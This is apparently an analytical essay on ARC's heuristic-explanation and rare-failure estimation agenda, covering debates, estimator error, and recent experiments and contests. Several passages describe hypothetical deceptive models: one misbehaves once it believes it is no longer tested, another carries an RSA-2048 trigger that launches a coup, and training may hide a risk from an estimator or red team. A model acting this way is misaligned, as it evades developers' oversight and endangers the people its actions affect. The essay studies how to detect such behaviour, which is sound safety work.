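*Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* says that ARC wants its explanations to be mathematical rather than in natural language. ARC's 2024 overview had a diagram showing heuristic explanations supporting the rest of the agenda, including the estimation of rare failures. Vaintrob thought the agenda relied too heavily on them. He considered it productive to study when researchers can treat parts of a system as independent, but he saw little evidence that this work should lead to a general theory of explanation.

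Vaintrob compared the plan to Stephen Wolfram's attempt to derive all of physics from cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. Cellular automata can be interesting, and even useful to physicists, without being the foundation of physics. He also wanted the work to be more closely tied to real networks. He asked which independence assumptions would capture the random-looking texture of a cat's fur in an image model, and wrote that nobody working on heuristic explanations had offered a guess.

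Vaintrob called most other interpretability work "story-centric", meaning that its researchers try to describe each phenomenon in language that suits it. He suspected that networks depend on particular features of the world and of learning, perhaps including rough symmetries and different behavior at different scales. He thought understanding would grow as people found a good theory for each feature, and he doubted that one formalism would fit them all. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) similarly describes research as a coordinated effort in which scientists use several experimental methods and refine their theories as results come in.

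Hilton called this probably the best critique of ARC's agenda he had read since the work on heuristic explanations began. He separated four positions that ARC might defend, each more specific than the last. He was comfortable defending the first, that explanations should be mathematical. The second adds an information-theoretic standard for what counts as a valid explanation, which he thought was promising. The third bases explanations on independence assumptions, which he considered a reasonable best guess. The fourth requires explanations to satisfy particular formal rules, and he said ARC had focused on this too much.

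Hilton's central argument for mathematics was that a sufficiently advanced model will have concepts for which people have no words, and current models may already have some. ARC also wants to reason theoretically about the worst case, and he did not see how anyone could analyze stories that way. He added that interpretability had so far done little to beat simpler methods on practical tasks. He also did not accept that complex systems require a separate treatment for every phenomenon. A simple training algorithm produces all of a network's complexity in small automatic steps, so a similar procedure might find the explanations.

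Vaintrob agreed that no easy story would explain an advanced model, but he rejected practical performance as the test of a young science. By that standard, Darwin would have earned no credit until breeders used his ideas to improve crops. He also thought ARC risked choosing its mathematics before it knew what the mathematics had to describe. In his example, physicists first noticed that some very different systems behave alike, then worked out which class of systems does so, and modern quantum field theory developed from there. He thought that if they had begun by trying to analyze magnet-like systems in general, they would have ended up roughly where Wolfram is.

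The most important disagreement for AI safety is over whether to rely on assumptions drawn from current networks. A theorist who plans for the worst case distrusts these assumptions because training might produce a model that violates them. Vaintrob replied that this danger applies mainly to exact assumptions, such as some quantity being zero, which the slightest change can break. Many of the most useful assumptions in physics survive small changes and fail only after large ones that observers would notice. If researchers could find similar assumptions for neural networks, a modest theory might remain useful even under some pressure toward deception. Vaintrob offered this as an intuition from physics and did not show that any particular assumption about trained networks is this robust.

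Hilton concluded that he and Vaintrob were not that far apart, since ARC was already using small networks to turn interpretability "stories" into partly formal explanations. But unfinished work would still have different benefits under their two approaches. Vaintrob's theories could be useful one at a time, each for the phenomenon it describes. Hilton's standard would have little practical use until it could be applied to a real network, but a program could then find explanations involving concepts nobody has named.

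ARC's position has also changed since this exchange. In its 2026 account, ARC says the 2024 overview omits much of what is now central to the agenda. The matching sampling principle judges an explanation by the accuracy of the estimates it supports. This allows explanations to take more forms and partly answers Vaintrob's complaint about independence. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* argues that the principle gives interpretability itself a clear goal, and that older goals such as "complete reverse-engineering" are too vague.

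In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano likewise calls ambitious interpretability "quite similar to ARC's agenda", especially when researchers want explanations strong enough to train against. He thinks people should analyze the two approaches in the same way, although he considers ARC's significantly more likely to work. Gao's circuits and ARC's estimators are both steps toward a detailed account of the whole network, so both approaches could lose most of their intended benefit if researchers never produce that account.

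Christiano groups less ambitious interpretability with existing efforts to shape how models generalize and to detect misalignment. He worries that developers who detect a problem may have no good response. They can put more work into their existing methods, which may have reached their limits, or slow down, which becomes harder the longer it lasts. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, by contrast, argues that strong evidence about a single incident would be valuable even to people who are pessimistic about alignment and want AI progress to pause, because it would help others take the warning seriously. Investigators could supply that evidence without knowing how to fix the model.

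## Whether an incomplete estimator's number can be trusted

ARC's three-condition catastrophe has a probability of $10^{-18}$ only if the conditions, each of which holds on one input in a million, are independent. Suppose they are nearly independent, but one input in a billion contains something that triggers all three, perhaps a news item that convinces the model that nobody is testing it any more. An estimator that misses this shared cause multiplies the three rates and returns $10^{-18}$, when the true probability is at least $10^{-9}$, a billion times higher.

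At a billion queries a day, the estimate implies one catastrophe every 2.7 million years, but the true rate is about one a day. That query volume is realistic, since *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, describes models that people query billions of times a day.

### Why the error is hard to see

Measuring each condition separately would not reveal the mistake, because the shared cause accounts for only one in a thousand occurrences of each, so their individual rates look normal. The mistake would show up in how often they occur together: when the first condition holds, the second also holds about one time in a thousand, instead of one in a million. But in three million runs, a tester would see the first condition only about three times, with roughly a 0.3% chance that the shared cause was behind any of them. Seeing the shared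 cause even once would take about a billion runs, which is enough to see the catastrophe itself.

A tester who can generate typical inputs that satisfy the first condition has a much easier job. A few thousand such inputs should include several that satisfy all three. So understanding one condition well can help test the independence assumption, even if the rest of the analysis is poor.

The possible error grows with the number of conditions. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a hypothetical detector that reports a catastrophe only when an action scores too high in 20 directions at once. If a different feature drives each score, and each feature occurs on one input in a hundred, multiplying the 20 probabilities gives $10^{-40}$. But if a single cause sets off all 20 features on one input in a trillion, that estimate is too low by a factor of $10^{28}$.

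A missed connection can also make an estimate too high. If the first of the three conditions always prevents the second, the catastrophe is impossible and $10^{-18}$ is an overestimate, but the error is too small to matter. If the conditions tend to occur together, the true probability could be as high as $10^{-6}$, a trillion times the estimate. When a danger requires several rare conditions to coincide, a missed mechanism therefore usually matters because it makes the estimate too low. When the conditions are common, an overestimate can matter too. Three conditions that each hold on one input in ten give an estimate of one in a thousand, which is a false alarm if the estimator has missed a safeguard that prevents them from coinciding.

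The probability of catastrophe also depends on the chance that the analysis is wrong. If there is a 1% chance that it missed a shared cause as common as the one above, the overall probability is at least $10^{-11}$, ten million times the estimate. To trust the estimate of $10^{-18}$, the analyst would need to put the chance of such an omission below one in a billion.

ARC is aware of the danger. Winer describes mechanistic estimation as breaking a frightening object into pieces that "can't conspire against you". He writes that studying a network one neuron at a time would fail because deception depends on how the parts interact. The pieces have to be both simple and independent of one another. A deceptive model's decision to misbehave could easily break that independence, because one decision may change many parts of its behavior together.

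Winer gives an example from number theory. Every whole number has either an even or an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. To estimate the balance between the two types below $2^{30}$, an estimator could assume that each type makes up half the total and that knowing one number's type doesn't help predict another's. Mathematicians have proved the first assumption but not the second. Winer says that this sort of estimator "could have terrible performance". ARC hopes that some further argument will always explain such a failure and correct the estimate. That would let researchers repair an error once they have the missing argument, but not detect that an argument is missing.

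Sampling can sometimes reveal that an estimator's explanation is incomplete. ARC reasons that if an estimator does worse than sampling after receiving its explanation, the explanation must have left out some structure. Researchers can run this check on ordinary behavior, where sampling is accurate, but not on failures too rare to sample, so an explanation could pass every available check and still omit the structure behind those failures. In the 2024 document, ARC describes how a method that learns features by modeling a network's typical behavior could have this problem. A "lethality" feature might be very informative about catastrophes but contribute almost nothing to predictions on ordinary inputs, so the method could easily miss it. ARC wanted a measure of error that was more sensitive to such features, and called defining one a major open question.

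ARC also does not require the estimator to verify its explanation. One reason is that a solution to the version of the problem in which a second program builds the explanation during training would already guarantee accuracy, on average over the randomness of training. The other is that some true claims have no short proof. If training tried many random settings of the weights and kept an extremely unlucky one, a program monitoring training could report this, but the estimator would have to accept the report without checking it. Under the alternative that ARC considers, checking would multiply the estimator's running time by the number of parameters, a trillionfold increase for a network with a trillion parameters. ARC does not expect that to be practical. The argument is reasonable for a finished method, but an unfinished one would lack the guarantee, and its explanation would still be unchecked.

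### Bounds that loosen but stay valid

By contrast, a proved upper bound stays valid when the analyst can prove less, but it becomes looser. The catastrophe cannot be more common than any one of its three conditions, so its probability is at most $10^{-6}$ whether or not the conditions share a cause. Proving that two of the conditions were independent would lower the bound to $10^{-12}$, and proving that all three were would lower it to $10^{-18}$. Neither proof is possible in the example with the shared cause, because the conditions there are not independent. An analyst who could prove nothing about the catastrophe would be left with a bound of 1, which is useless because it holds for any probability.

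The bound gets larger when the analyst understands less, so readers can see the effect of what the analyst doesn't know. If the analyst overlooks something, an estimate can instead get smaller while looking just as precise as before.

The bound depends on proof that the catastrophe cannot happen by another route and that the conditions are as rare as claimed. In practice, a tester might only measure how often the conditions occur. Three million runs without seeing a condition would support a rate below one in a million with about 95% confidence, but this is weaker than a proof and applies only to the kinds of input tested.

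The main disadvantage is looseness. At a billion queries a day, a bound of $10^{-6}$ allows for a thousand catastrophes a day. That is a thousand times too high with the shared cause and a trillion times too high if the conditions are independent. Because the bound is the same in both cases, it gives a developer no reason to prefer the much safer model.

ARC has described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, the practice of proving mathematically that a program has some property. Its estimators don't provide a proof, but their numbers could be much closer to the truth than a proven bound. An unfinished estimator would be easier to interpret if its users always reported such a bound alongside the estimate. For example, if the estimate were $10^{-18}$ and the bound $10^{-6}$, readers would know that the twelve orders of magnitude between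 them depend on unproved assumptions.

### Correlations in the data

The mechanism an estimator misses can also lie outside the model. Matolcsi's 2025 critique begins with such a case in the part of his series on rare-output estimation. Suppose that a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and that each property appears in only two of 10,000 sampled prompts. Multiplying the rates gives $(2/10{,}000)^3$, or $8 \times 10^{-12}$. But Matolcsi notes that the three properties may well go together in real messages, or tend to exclude one another. If one in a hundred of the extremely unkind prompts also had the other two properties, the rate would be two in a million, which is 250,000 times higher. Even a perfect analysis of the weights might not reveal this, because the correlation comes from the people writing the prompts.

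According to Matolcsi, ARC replied that nobody can hope to do better. ARC argued that if the model has learned the correlation, a good explanation will include it, and if not, developers do not need information the model lacks. Matolcsi considers this reasonable, but thinks it leaves little hope of predicting ordinary accidents, such as the hostile outbursts of "Sydney", an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. A model usually contains no estimate of how often users will provoke it. Such accidents would still matter a great deal if the model controlled critical infrastructure or an autonomous military unit.

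Hilton's concession that realistic applications cannot avoid empirical regularities applies here. Even in the one exception he had considered, where the catastrophe and the input distribution are mathematically defined, the model would still have learned from real data, and explaining the catastrophe might require facts about that data. A network that turns random numbers into prompts could supply the distribution, but it would also have to learn from real data to make the prompts realistic, so it would have the same problem.

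By 2026, ARC had a more definite plan for the data. Winer gives a simple case in which the inputs follow a bell curve whose width is known but whose average is not. The estimator uses samples to estimate the average, then calculates the model's expected output from the resulting curve. Its squared error still falls in inverse proportion to the number of samples, but it is smaller than the error from running each sample through the model and averaging the outputs. However, the method has to assume a type of distribution, and estimates for rare combinations may depend mostly on that assumption. Two distributions can fit the same 10,000 prompts equally well and still imply very different rates at which three rare properties coincide.

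Christiano's revised plan is also more specific about the simple facts that ARC would take from data, one of which might be that a calculator returns correct answers. ARC would represent these facts with flexible learned models, similar to those in ordinary machine learning, and judge them by how well they predict intermediate quantities. A claim such as "the model always behaves nicely when asked" could not count as a simple fact, because it is about as complicated as the model itself.

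This is a good answer to the worry that ARC might accept dangerous behavior as a brute fact. It is a weaker answer for the three-property prompt. If that combination hardly ever appeared in training, training would have done little to teach either the model or ARC's system how common it is, so the estimated probability of an accidental failure could still be badly wrong.

### What it means to know as much as the model

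Matolcsi never managed to work out exactly what ARC's standard of knowing as much as the model means, but he distinguishes two possible meanings. One is that the estimator should recover the expectations that training has built into the weights, whether or not the model ever uses them explicitly. He tests this idea by asking how likely ChatGPT is, when prompted with ten random English words, to write at least a hundred words and end with "I want to kill you".

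He thinks a reliable estimate is clearly impossible, because so many unlikely stories could lead to that ending. Each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so the estimator has to add up the probabilities of an immense number of routes. An incomplete estimator might count the obvious ones, such as a story with a murderer in it, and miss the rest, which would make its total too low. If ChatGPT can search the web while it writes, the probability also depends on what it finds.

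The other possible meaning is a scheming model's own estimate of how likely its signal is. Matolcsi sees extracting this estimate as the older problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is finding out what a model has internally concluded when it may conceal it. The information is in the particular run in which the model makes its plan, and he does not see how tracking probabilities over a whole distribution of inputs would help.

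Christiano has since offered a clearer standard. ARC would like to learn roughly the same facts about the environment as the model does. Training changes the model only to reduce its loss, so he thinks learning everything about the environment needed to predict that loss should capture at least everything the model could have learned. Researchers could check whether a system meets this standard, which is an improvement on asking what a model knows. He admits this part of the plan has had less attention than the rest. The standard also covers only what the model learns during training, and a deployed model that reads the news may learn about a trigger later.

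### Training that exploits the errors

Matolcsi also worries about training a model to lower a flawed estimate. In the shared-cause example, suppose that an estimator has noticed the cause and correctly returns about $10^{-9}$. Training could lower the estimate by removing the cause, or by changing the network so that the same cause acts through connections the estimator does not cover. Either change lowers the estimate to $10^{-18}$, so training rewards both equally, even though the second does not lower the risk. This can happen without the model intending any deception.

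ARC aims for an estimator that withstands this pressure. Winer's description of the plan includes an "adversarially robust estimator", and he believes that getting one requires watching structure form during training. This might work if the monitoring catches every relevant change, but training would favor changes that an incomplete monitor happened to miss.

Before training began, developers would also need input distributions on which the model might misbehave. Matolcsi thinks it would be very hard to describe a complicated distribution in which every input is realistic, and even harder to predict that the model might misbehave on it without being able to name a single input that would make it do so.

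ARC's partial answer is to use the inputs a red team (people or programs looking for inputs that cause failures) might produce as the distribution, so nobody has to write one down from scratch. The red team's search may fail nearly every time and still have a tiny chance of success, which the estimator tries to calculate. A deceptive model might recognize almost all of the red team's inputs as tests, but ARC expects it to make an occasional mistake, which would give it a higher probability of catastrophe than an honest model. This approach depends on the red team having some chance of producing an input that the model mistakes for real use.

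### A trigger too rare to train away

In an example that Matolcsi takes from Christiano, the red team has essentially no chance of triggering the bad behavior. RSA-2048 is a published 2,048-bit number, the product of two primes nobody has found. Finding the primes is extremely hard, but checking them takes one multiplication. Suppose a model behaves perfectly until its input contains the two primes, and then launches a coup. One day, people will probably have enough computing power to factor the number, and including the primes in an input will then trigger the coup.

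Developers cannot include the right primes in a test because they do not have them. If each prime is 1,024 bits long, a random string of that length matches one of them with a probability of about $10^{-308}$. If the model also has ordinary accidents at a rate of one in a trillion, reducing those by a tenth would lower the estimate by $10^{-13}$, about $10^{295}$ times as much as removing the trigger would. Training the model to lower the estimate would therefore give practically no reward for removing the trigger.

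Unlike the shared-cause problem, this one can arise even when the estimate is exactly right. The model is very unlikely to misbehave on the test distribution. The danger is that the inputs change when someone publishes the primes.

A cruder estimator might do better by accident. It might fit a smooth curve to the internal value that indicates a successful check and estimate that the check will succeed on one in a trillion inputs. That would be a huge overestimate, but it would be large enough to give training a usable signal. The same estimator would probably also raise false alarms about many harmless checks, so it wouldn't really solve the problem.

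ARC accepted the objection. Matolcsi reports that ARC expected to need more sophisticated estimation methods for the worst case, or to rely on mechanistic anomaly detection instead. He knew of no proposed solution. Hilton listed the risk that estimates get "lost in the noise" among the objections that worried him most. Christiano's later revisions make explanations more complete and less dependent on particular questions, but a more complete explanation does not by itself make the trigger more likely on the test distribution. It would have to help answer a different question, such as what the model would do if the check succeeded.

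### How much accuracy each use requires

Matolcsi separates estimates that developers treat as real probabilities from estimates they only try to reduce. The shared-cause example suggests further distinctions, because the same error can make an estimate useless for one purpose and leave it almost as useful for another.

An incomplete estimator is hardest to use in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. Suppose a developer promises less than one catastrophe a century at a billion queries a day. The probability per query must then be below about $3 \times 10^{-14}$. An estimate of $10^{-18}$ would easily meet that limit, although the true rate of $10^{-9}$ is more than 30,000 times too high. The valid bound of $10^{-6}$ is too loose to show that any model meets the limit, even one that does. A safety case needs either a much tighter bound or strong evidence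 that the estimator has left out nothing important, and an incomplete estimator provides neither. It could still give a reason to delay a release if it returned a high probability and investigators confirmed the mechanism behind it.

Comparing two models requires less accuracy, because an error that affects both equally does not change their order. But the comparison can be badly wrong when only one of them contains a mechanism the estimator misses. A model with a correctly estimated risk of $10^{-12}$ would look a million times worse than the model in the shared-cause example, even though it is a thousand times safer.

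ARC argues that even rough estimates should separate deceptive models from honest ones. Catastrophic actions are complicated, so an honest model will almost never take one by accident, while a deceptive model will sometimes take one deliberately. The estimator only has to detect that the deceptive model might act deliberately under some conditions, which doesn't require measuring the honest model's tiny accident rate. If ARC is right about the size of the gap, an estimate that is off by a factor of a thousand may still distinguish the two models. But if the estimator misses the mechanism by which the deceptive model decides to act, both models could get the same low estimate. For this comparison, developers should therefore worry more about which parts of the model the estimator covers than about how precise it is.

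Training against the estimate is harder than using it to rank two finished models, even though both depend on differences between estimates. Suppose one in a thousand of the changes that lower the estimate does so by hiding a risk. A single comparison will seldom involve such a change, but a training run that accepts a million changes could include about a thousand of them. An incomplete estimator might help remove a mechanism that developers already understand, especially if they train briefly and then check the result by other means. Long training against it is more dangerous, and it makes the final estimate poor evidence of safety because the training selected for a low number. ARC's full plan would need an estimator good enough for both training and a safety case.

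An alarm needs the least accuracy. In the discussion below *Returning to ARC*, Christiano expects the estimate to jump during a takeover attempt. Developers would watch for that jump, so a constant error in the estimate would do little harm. An alarm might also catch the RSA-2048 trigger. Developers cannot put the primes in a test, but once the primes appear in a real prompt, the estimator can analyze that prompt instead of averaging over all the prompts that might have arrived.

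The difficulty is the number of false alarms. At a billion queries a day, an alarm that goes off wrongly on one query in a million would produce a thousand false alarms a day. Developers could restrict the alarm to high-stakes actions or investigate only the largest jumps. They would also have to run it in time to stop the model, which could be expensive if each check takes as much compute as many runs of the model.

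An incomplete estimator can warn developers about the mechanisms it covers, as long as they do not take the absence of a warning as evidence of safety. It could still detect one mechanism while missing another, and it could become useful in more cases as researchers explained more mechanisms. Developers would lose much of this benefit if they trained the model to avoid triggering warnings.

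## What unfinished estimators have delivered since 2022

In October 2024, ARC published its first comparison of estimation methods on language models, and the methods that performed best did not draw on its 2022 theory. ARC's clearest success since then has been on networks with random weights. Other researchers can now predict some rare failures of real language models with very little knowledge of how those models work.

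### The first tests on language models

Wu and Hilton studied a version of the problem narrow enough that they could check the answers. Their small transformers always output the highest-scoring token, so the only randomness was in the input, and the rare event was the model outputting one chosen token. They built eight artificial input distributions, including strings of hexadecimal characters, random Python tokens and runs of capital letters after "He screamed:". For each distribution, they picked up to 256 target tokens that were too rare to measure with 65,000 ordinary runs. They finalized their methods on four of the distributions before trying the other four, and the results were similar on both sets.

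Both of their importance sampling methods search for inputs that produce the target. The simpler one works out how much each possible token at each position tends to raise the target's score, then draws the helpful tokens more often. It treats every position separately, so it can miss a target that appears only when, say, the last two tokens match. The other takes a random walk through the possible inputs, changing one token at a time, and can find tokens that work in combination. Wu and Hilton compared these with the bell-curve fit and the method that recombines pieces of the last hidden layer, neither of which searches for inputs that produce the target.

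They scored each method with a loss that depends only on the ratio of the true probability $p$ to the estimate $q$:

$$D(p,q)=\frac{p}{q}-\ln\frac{p}{q}-1.$$

A perfect estimate scores zero, a tenfold overestimate 1.4 and a tenfold underestimate 6.7. Ordinary squared error would have told them very little, because mistaking $10^{-9}$ for $10^{-6}$ gives a squared error of only about $10^{-12}$. The average losses over the eight distributions were:

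| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer for every target | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell-curve fit | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Last-layer method | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The first row stands in for naive sampling.

Wu and Hilton also measured squared error in the logarithm of the probability, which is easier to picture. On the four-layer model, this corresponds to a typical error of a factor of about 5 for the random walk, 9 for the last-layer method and 14 for the constant answer. These figures understate the error a developer would face, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's raw output with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of the other targets. A developer facing an unknown failure rate would not have those probabilities.

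If the two pieces of the internal values are independent and contribute equally to the rare event, the last-layer method needs only about $1/\sqrt{p}$ runs to detect an event of probability $p$. For a one-in-a-billion event, that is about 32,000 runs instead of a billion. But when Wu and Hilton gave the method many more runs than its usual budget, its accuracy improved and then leveled off below that of importance sampling. They attributed this to the independence assumption. The two pieces were uncorrelated but not independent, and extra runs cannot correct the resulting error.

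The method's lead over the constant answer also shrank with depth, from 0.80 on the one-layer model to 0.46 on the four-layer one. It beat both importance sampling methods in only one of the 24 combinations of model and distribution. Its one practical advantage was that a single set of runs covered all 256 targets, while importance sampling needed a new search for each. A developer with a long list of outputs to check could therefore use it to get rough answers with much less compute.

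Matolcsi, who contributed some theory to the project, considers the outcome a negative result for ARC's agenda because the method inspired by ARC's ideas did worse than the baseline, but he adds that these were only first experiments and settle nothing. Wu and Hilton still preferred to pursue methods like the last-layer one. Training on the failing inputs that importance sampling finds is essentially the adversarial training that developers already do, whereas a method that needs no failing inputs might reduce failures that no search can find. This is a good reason to keep working on such methods, but the experiment did not test whether they can do this, since the importance sampling searches mostly succeeded.

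### Predicting rare failures from the outside

Wu and Hilton point out that a developer worried about a single token could filter it out. Realistic failures take many tokens, and more recent work has studied whole replies from ordinary language models. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri hold the prompt fixed and study the randomness in the reply, since the same harmful request might be refused 99,999 times and answered once.

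Their method relies on a second version of the model that misbehaves often. They used Qwen 3 4B, an open language model, and an "abliterated" copy that lacks the direction in the internal values associated with refusing. At each step of a reply, both versions give every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and the method mixes the two sets of scores:

$$\ell_\alpha=\alpha\,\ell_{\text{original}}+(1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{abliterated}}.$$

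At $\alpha=0$ the replies come from the abliterated copy, and at $\alpha=1$ from the original. Pernice and Aranguri found that once the model complies less than half the time, the logarithm of its compliance rate falls in a roughly straight line as $\alpha$ rises, so they can measure the rate where compliance is common and extend the line to $\alpha=1$. If a model complied 10% of the time at $\alpha=0.4$ and 1% of the time at $\alpha=0.6$, the line would predict 0.01% for the original model.

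To test this, they took harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and kept those that the model refused 100 times out of 100. They used 100,000 replies to each request to separate those the model sometimes answered from those it never did. Their method distinguished the two groups as well as naive sampling did with up to 30 times as many replies. It also beat importance sampling from the abliterated copy. By their account, Angell and colleagues had earlier cut the number of replies needed by a factor of 10 to 20 with importance sampling from an optimized distribution.

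Sorting requests into two groups is easier than estimating a rate. A method could rank every request correctly while underestimating every rate tenfold, and still show the same 30-fold saving. Pernice and Aranguri also acknowledge that the straight line is only an observation and may not hold in other settings.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues at Anthropic worked on a related problem, forecasting how the highest risk among the responses to randomly chosen queries rises as the number of queries grows. Pernice and Aranguri suspect that this trend may reflect the harmfulness of the dataset's prompts more than the range of replies a model gives in one situation, and they regard the two approaches as complementary. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* offers a more general framework for generating rare events, estimating their probabilities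 and analyzing the errors.

An unfinished white-box estimator (one that uses the model's weights and internal values) would currently add little to these methods for ordinary harmful replies. These methods already work on whole replies from a four-billion-parameter model. Wu and Hilton's last-layer method handled only single tokens from much smaller models, and importance sampling outperformed it there. Pernice and Aranguri did not test the last-layer method on their requests, so there is no direct comparison.

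A white-box estimator would add more when there is nothing to extrapolate from. Hilton's toy model misbehaves when its estimate of the year is 2032 or later. Removing a refusal direction would not change that estimate, so for a prompt written in 2026, both versions might behave well at every value of $\alpha$. Pernice and Aranguri's procedure would then return its default answer of one in a million, whatever the true rate. ARC hopes to handle such cases but has not yet done so for a trained language model.

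Partial knowledge of a model's internals has already helped, more modestly. Knowing one direction that matters for refusal was enough to produce the badly behaved copy that the extrapolation needs, though it explains very little of the model and gives no failure rate by itself. Developers could often manage without knowing the direction, because they usually have versions of their models with less safety training.

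### Wide random networks

The networks in ARC's May 2026 paper are multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, among the simplest kinds of neural network. Wu and colleagues estimated the networks' average output over random inputs by working through them one layer at a time.

The inputs are independent and follow a bell curve. Each neuron in the first layer adds them up with different weights, and this sum also follows a bell curve, with a spread that depends only on the weights. The network then replaces negative values with zero. If a neuron's value had mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ before this step, its mean afterwards is

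$$\mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma)+\sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma),$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ is the area under it to the left of a given point. When $\mu$ is zero, the new mean is about $0.4\sigma$. Each neuron in the second layer adds up hundreds of these clipped values. A single clipped value does not follow a bell curve, but the sum of many nearly unrelated ones almost does, so the algorithm can treat it as a bell curve and repeat the calculation until it reaches the output.

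The approximation introduces a small error at each layer. To reduce it, the algorithm tracks cumulants, a series of statistics that begins with means and covariances (which measure how pairs of neurons vary together). The third and later cumulants are zero for a bell curve, so they measure how the real distribution departs from one. In a network of width $n$ and fixed depth, tracking cumulants up to order $K$ makes the squared error shrink in proportion to $1/n^K$. But the number of cumulants grows quickly. At width 256, a full table of the third-order ones has about 17 million entries. Storing the table in a compressed form reduces computation by roughly a factor of $n$.

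Wu and colleagues prove that, for a wide enough network, that version needs about $n$ times less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy. The proof covers fixed depths, sufficiently small errors and networks whose nonlinear step is a polynomial. The networks in their main experiments replace negative values with zero, which is not a polynomial operation, so the evidence for those networks is empirical.

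Christiano and colleagues described this general method in 2022, but its original form would have failed. When Wu and colleagues removed two refinements, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider. One refinement is to calculate each neuron's own variance exactly. A short approximate formula is good enough for two different neurons, because their correlation shrinks as the network gets wider, but a neuron's correlation with itself does not shrink. The other refinement, for odd values of $K$, is to track one summary number from the next order up. ARC's researchers found these details only because their goal was to outperform random sampling, according to their paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026).

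The advantage depended on depth. At width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. Sampling error does not build up from layer to layer, because each run passes through the whole network exactly. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error of their method is at most proportional to $(L/n)^K$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers, $n$ is the width and $K$ is the order of the estimate. If so, doubling the depth of a network could make the squared error of a third-order estimate eight times larger, and doubling the width as well would cancel the increase.

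They also tested rare events by estimating how often an output neuron's value before the final step would exceed 3. Sampling with a similar amount of computation allows about 5,695 runs, which is of little use for probabilities much below one in 5,700. At probabilities a hundred times smaller, about two in a million, the third-order estimate had a typical error of less than 30%. It was more accurate than every alternative until the probability was nearly 10,000 times below the sampling limit, after which no method did much better than an estimate of zero.

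Part of the gain came from calculating the third-order statistics from the weights. When Wu and colleagues measured the same statistics by sampling and extrapolated from those, the results were worse. This is much better evidence for ARC's approach than the 2024 comparison, since the analytic calculation itself now provides the advantage. But the test is easy in an important way, because a random network has no learned mechanism that an unusual input could trigger. Its rare outputs are just the far tail of a distribution already close to a bell curve.

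The advantage is also smaller in actual running time. Wu and colleagues counted arithmetic operations, and their unoptimized code often takes longer than sampling to reach the same accuracy. When they trained an eight-neuron-wide network to imitate a 16-neuron-wide one, training on the calculated loss worked slightly worse than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because sampling errors vary randomly and partly cancel over many training steps, while a calculated estimate can push the network in the same wrong direction every time.

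ARC does not expect the present algorithm to work on trained networks. The algorithm starts from bell curves and tracks the lowest-order departures from them, but training can make particular higher-order departures much more important. ARC suspects that the estimator could use information gathered during training to select which ones to track. ARC compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the inductive step to be much harder.

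### Small trained networks

ARC's AlgZoo collection is a natural place to try that step, because its networks are tiny but have learned something. As of August 2026, ARC had not explained them to its own standard. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) says that good white-box estimates are hard to design for trained networks, "even for tiny models".

Even a small network can be hard for ARC's method if it is narrow. The bell-curve approximation works because each neuron adds up many nearly unrelated values, and a narrow network has few values to add. Wu and colleagues found that their algorithms did poorly on narrow networks even with random weights, and that tracking more cumulants sometimes made results worse. They do not know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling on a narrow random network as the required accuracy increases.

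Small networks also take little compute to run, which makes sampling harder to beat. One run of a network with 1,000 weights takes about 2,000 arithmetic operations, so a billion runs take about two trillion, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds. An estimator can't match sampling at that compute budget if it leaves out much of what the network has learned.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

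In May 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning contests, invited the public to improve on ARC's algorithms for random networks. Entrants submit a program that receives a network's weights and estimates the average output of each neuron in the last layer. The score combines the squared error with the share of the computing budget used, which AIcrowd measures mainly in arithmetic operations rather than running time. The rules allow any method, including sampling, but the organizers expected the best methods to avoid sampling.

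The warm-up round used networks of width 256 with eight hidden layers. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced that Phase 1, which opened on June 18, would use 32 layers and a computing budget four times as large, enough for about 65,000 plain runs of each network. The extra depth made the task much harder for ARC's approach. If the conjectured error formula is right, its limit on a third-order estimate's error is 512 times higher at 32 layers than at four.

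Official results are not yet available. AIcrowd was still re-evaluating the Phase 1 entries privately when it announced Phase 2 (*Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, 2026), which closes on October 17, 2026. For now, the best evidence is entrants' write-ups of their own methods, none of them peer-reviewed. One entrant, jamesrahenry (2026), surveyed these write-ups with help from a language model in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*. The write-ups surveyed are probably far from representative. An earlier version of the survey, *A technique census of Phase 1*, cites an entrant who found 864 submissions with better scores than his own, nearly all of them undocumented.

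Among the published methods, structured sampling did best. Doubling the input to one of these networks doubles its output, so an estimator can handle the input's length exactly and average only over its direction. Random directions crowd together in some places and leave gaps in others, so several entrants used a fixed set of about 66,000 evenly spread directions, in opposite pairs. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reports a score 4.2 times better than plain sampling. Its squared error was about 2.7 times lower, and the rest of the improvement came from using less compute.

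These directions are the same for every network, so the main improvement comes from the symmetry of the inputs and doesn't require explaining the particular weights. Entrants did use the internal values to save computation, for example by skipping neurons that almost never fired and using ordinary linear algebra for neurons that were always on. This is useful knowledge about a network, but it is not a mechanistic estimate.

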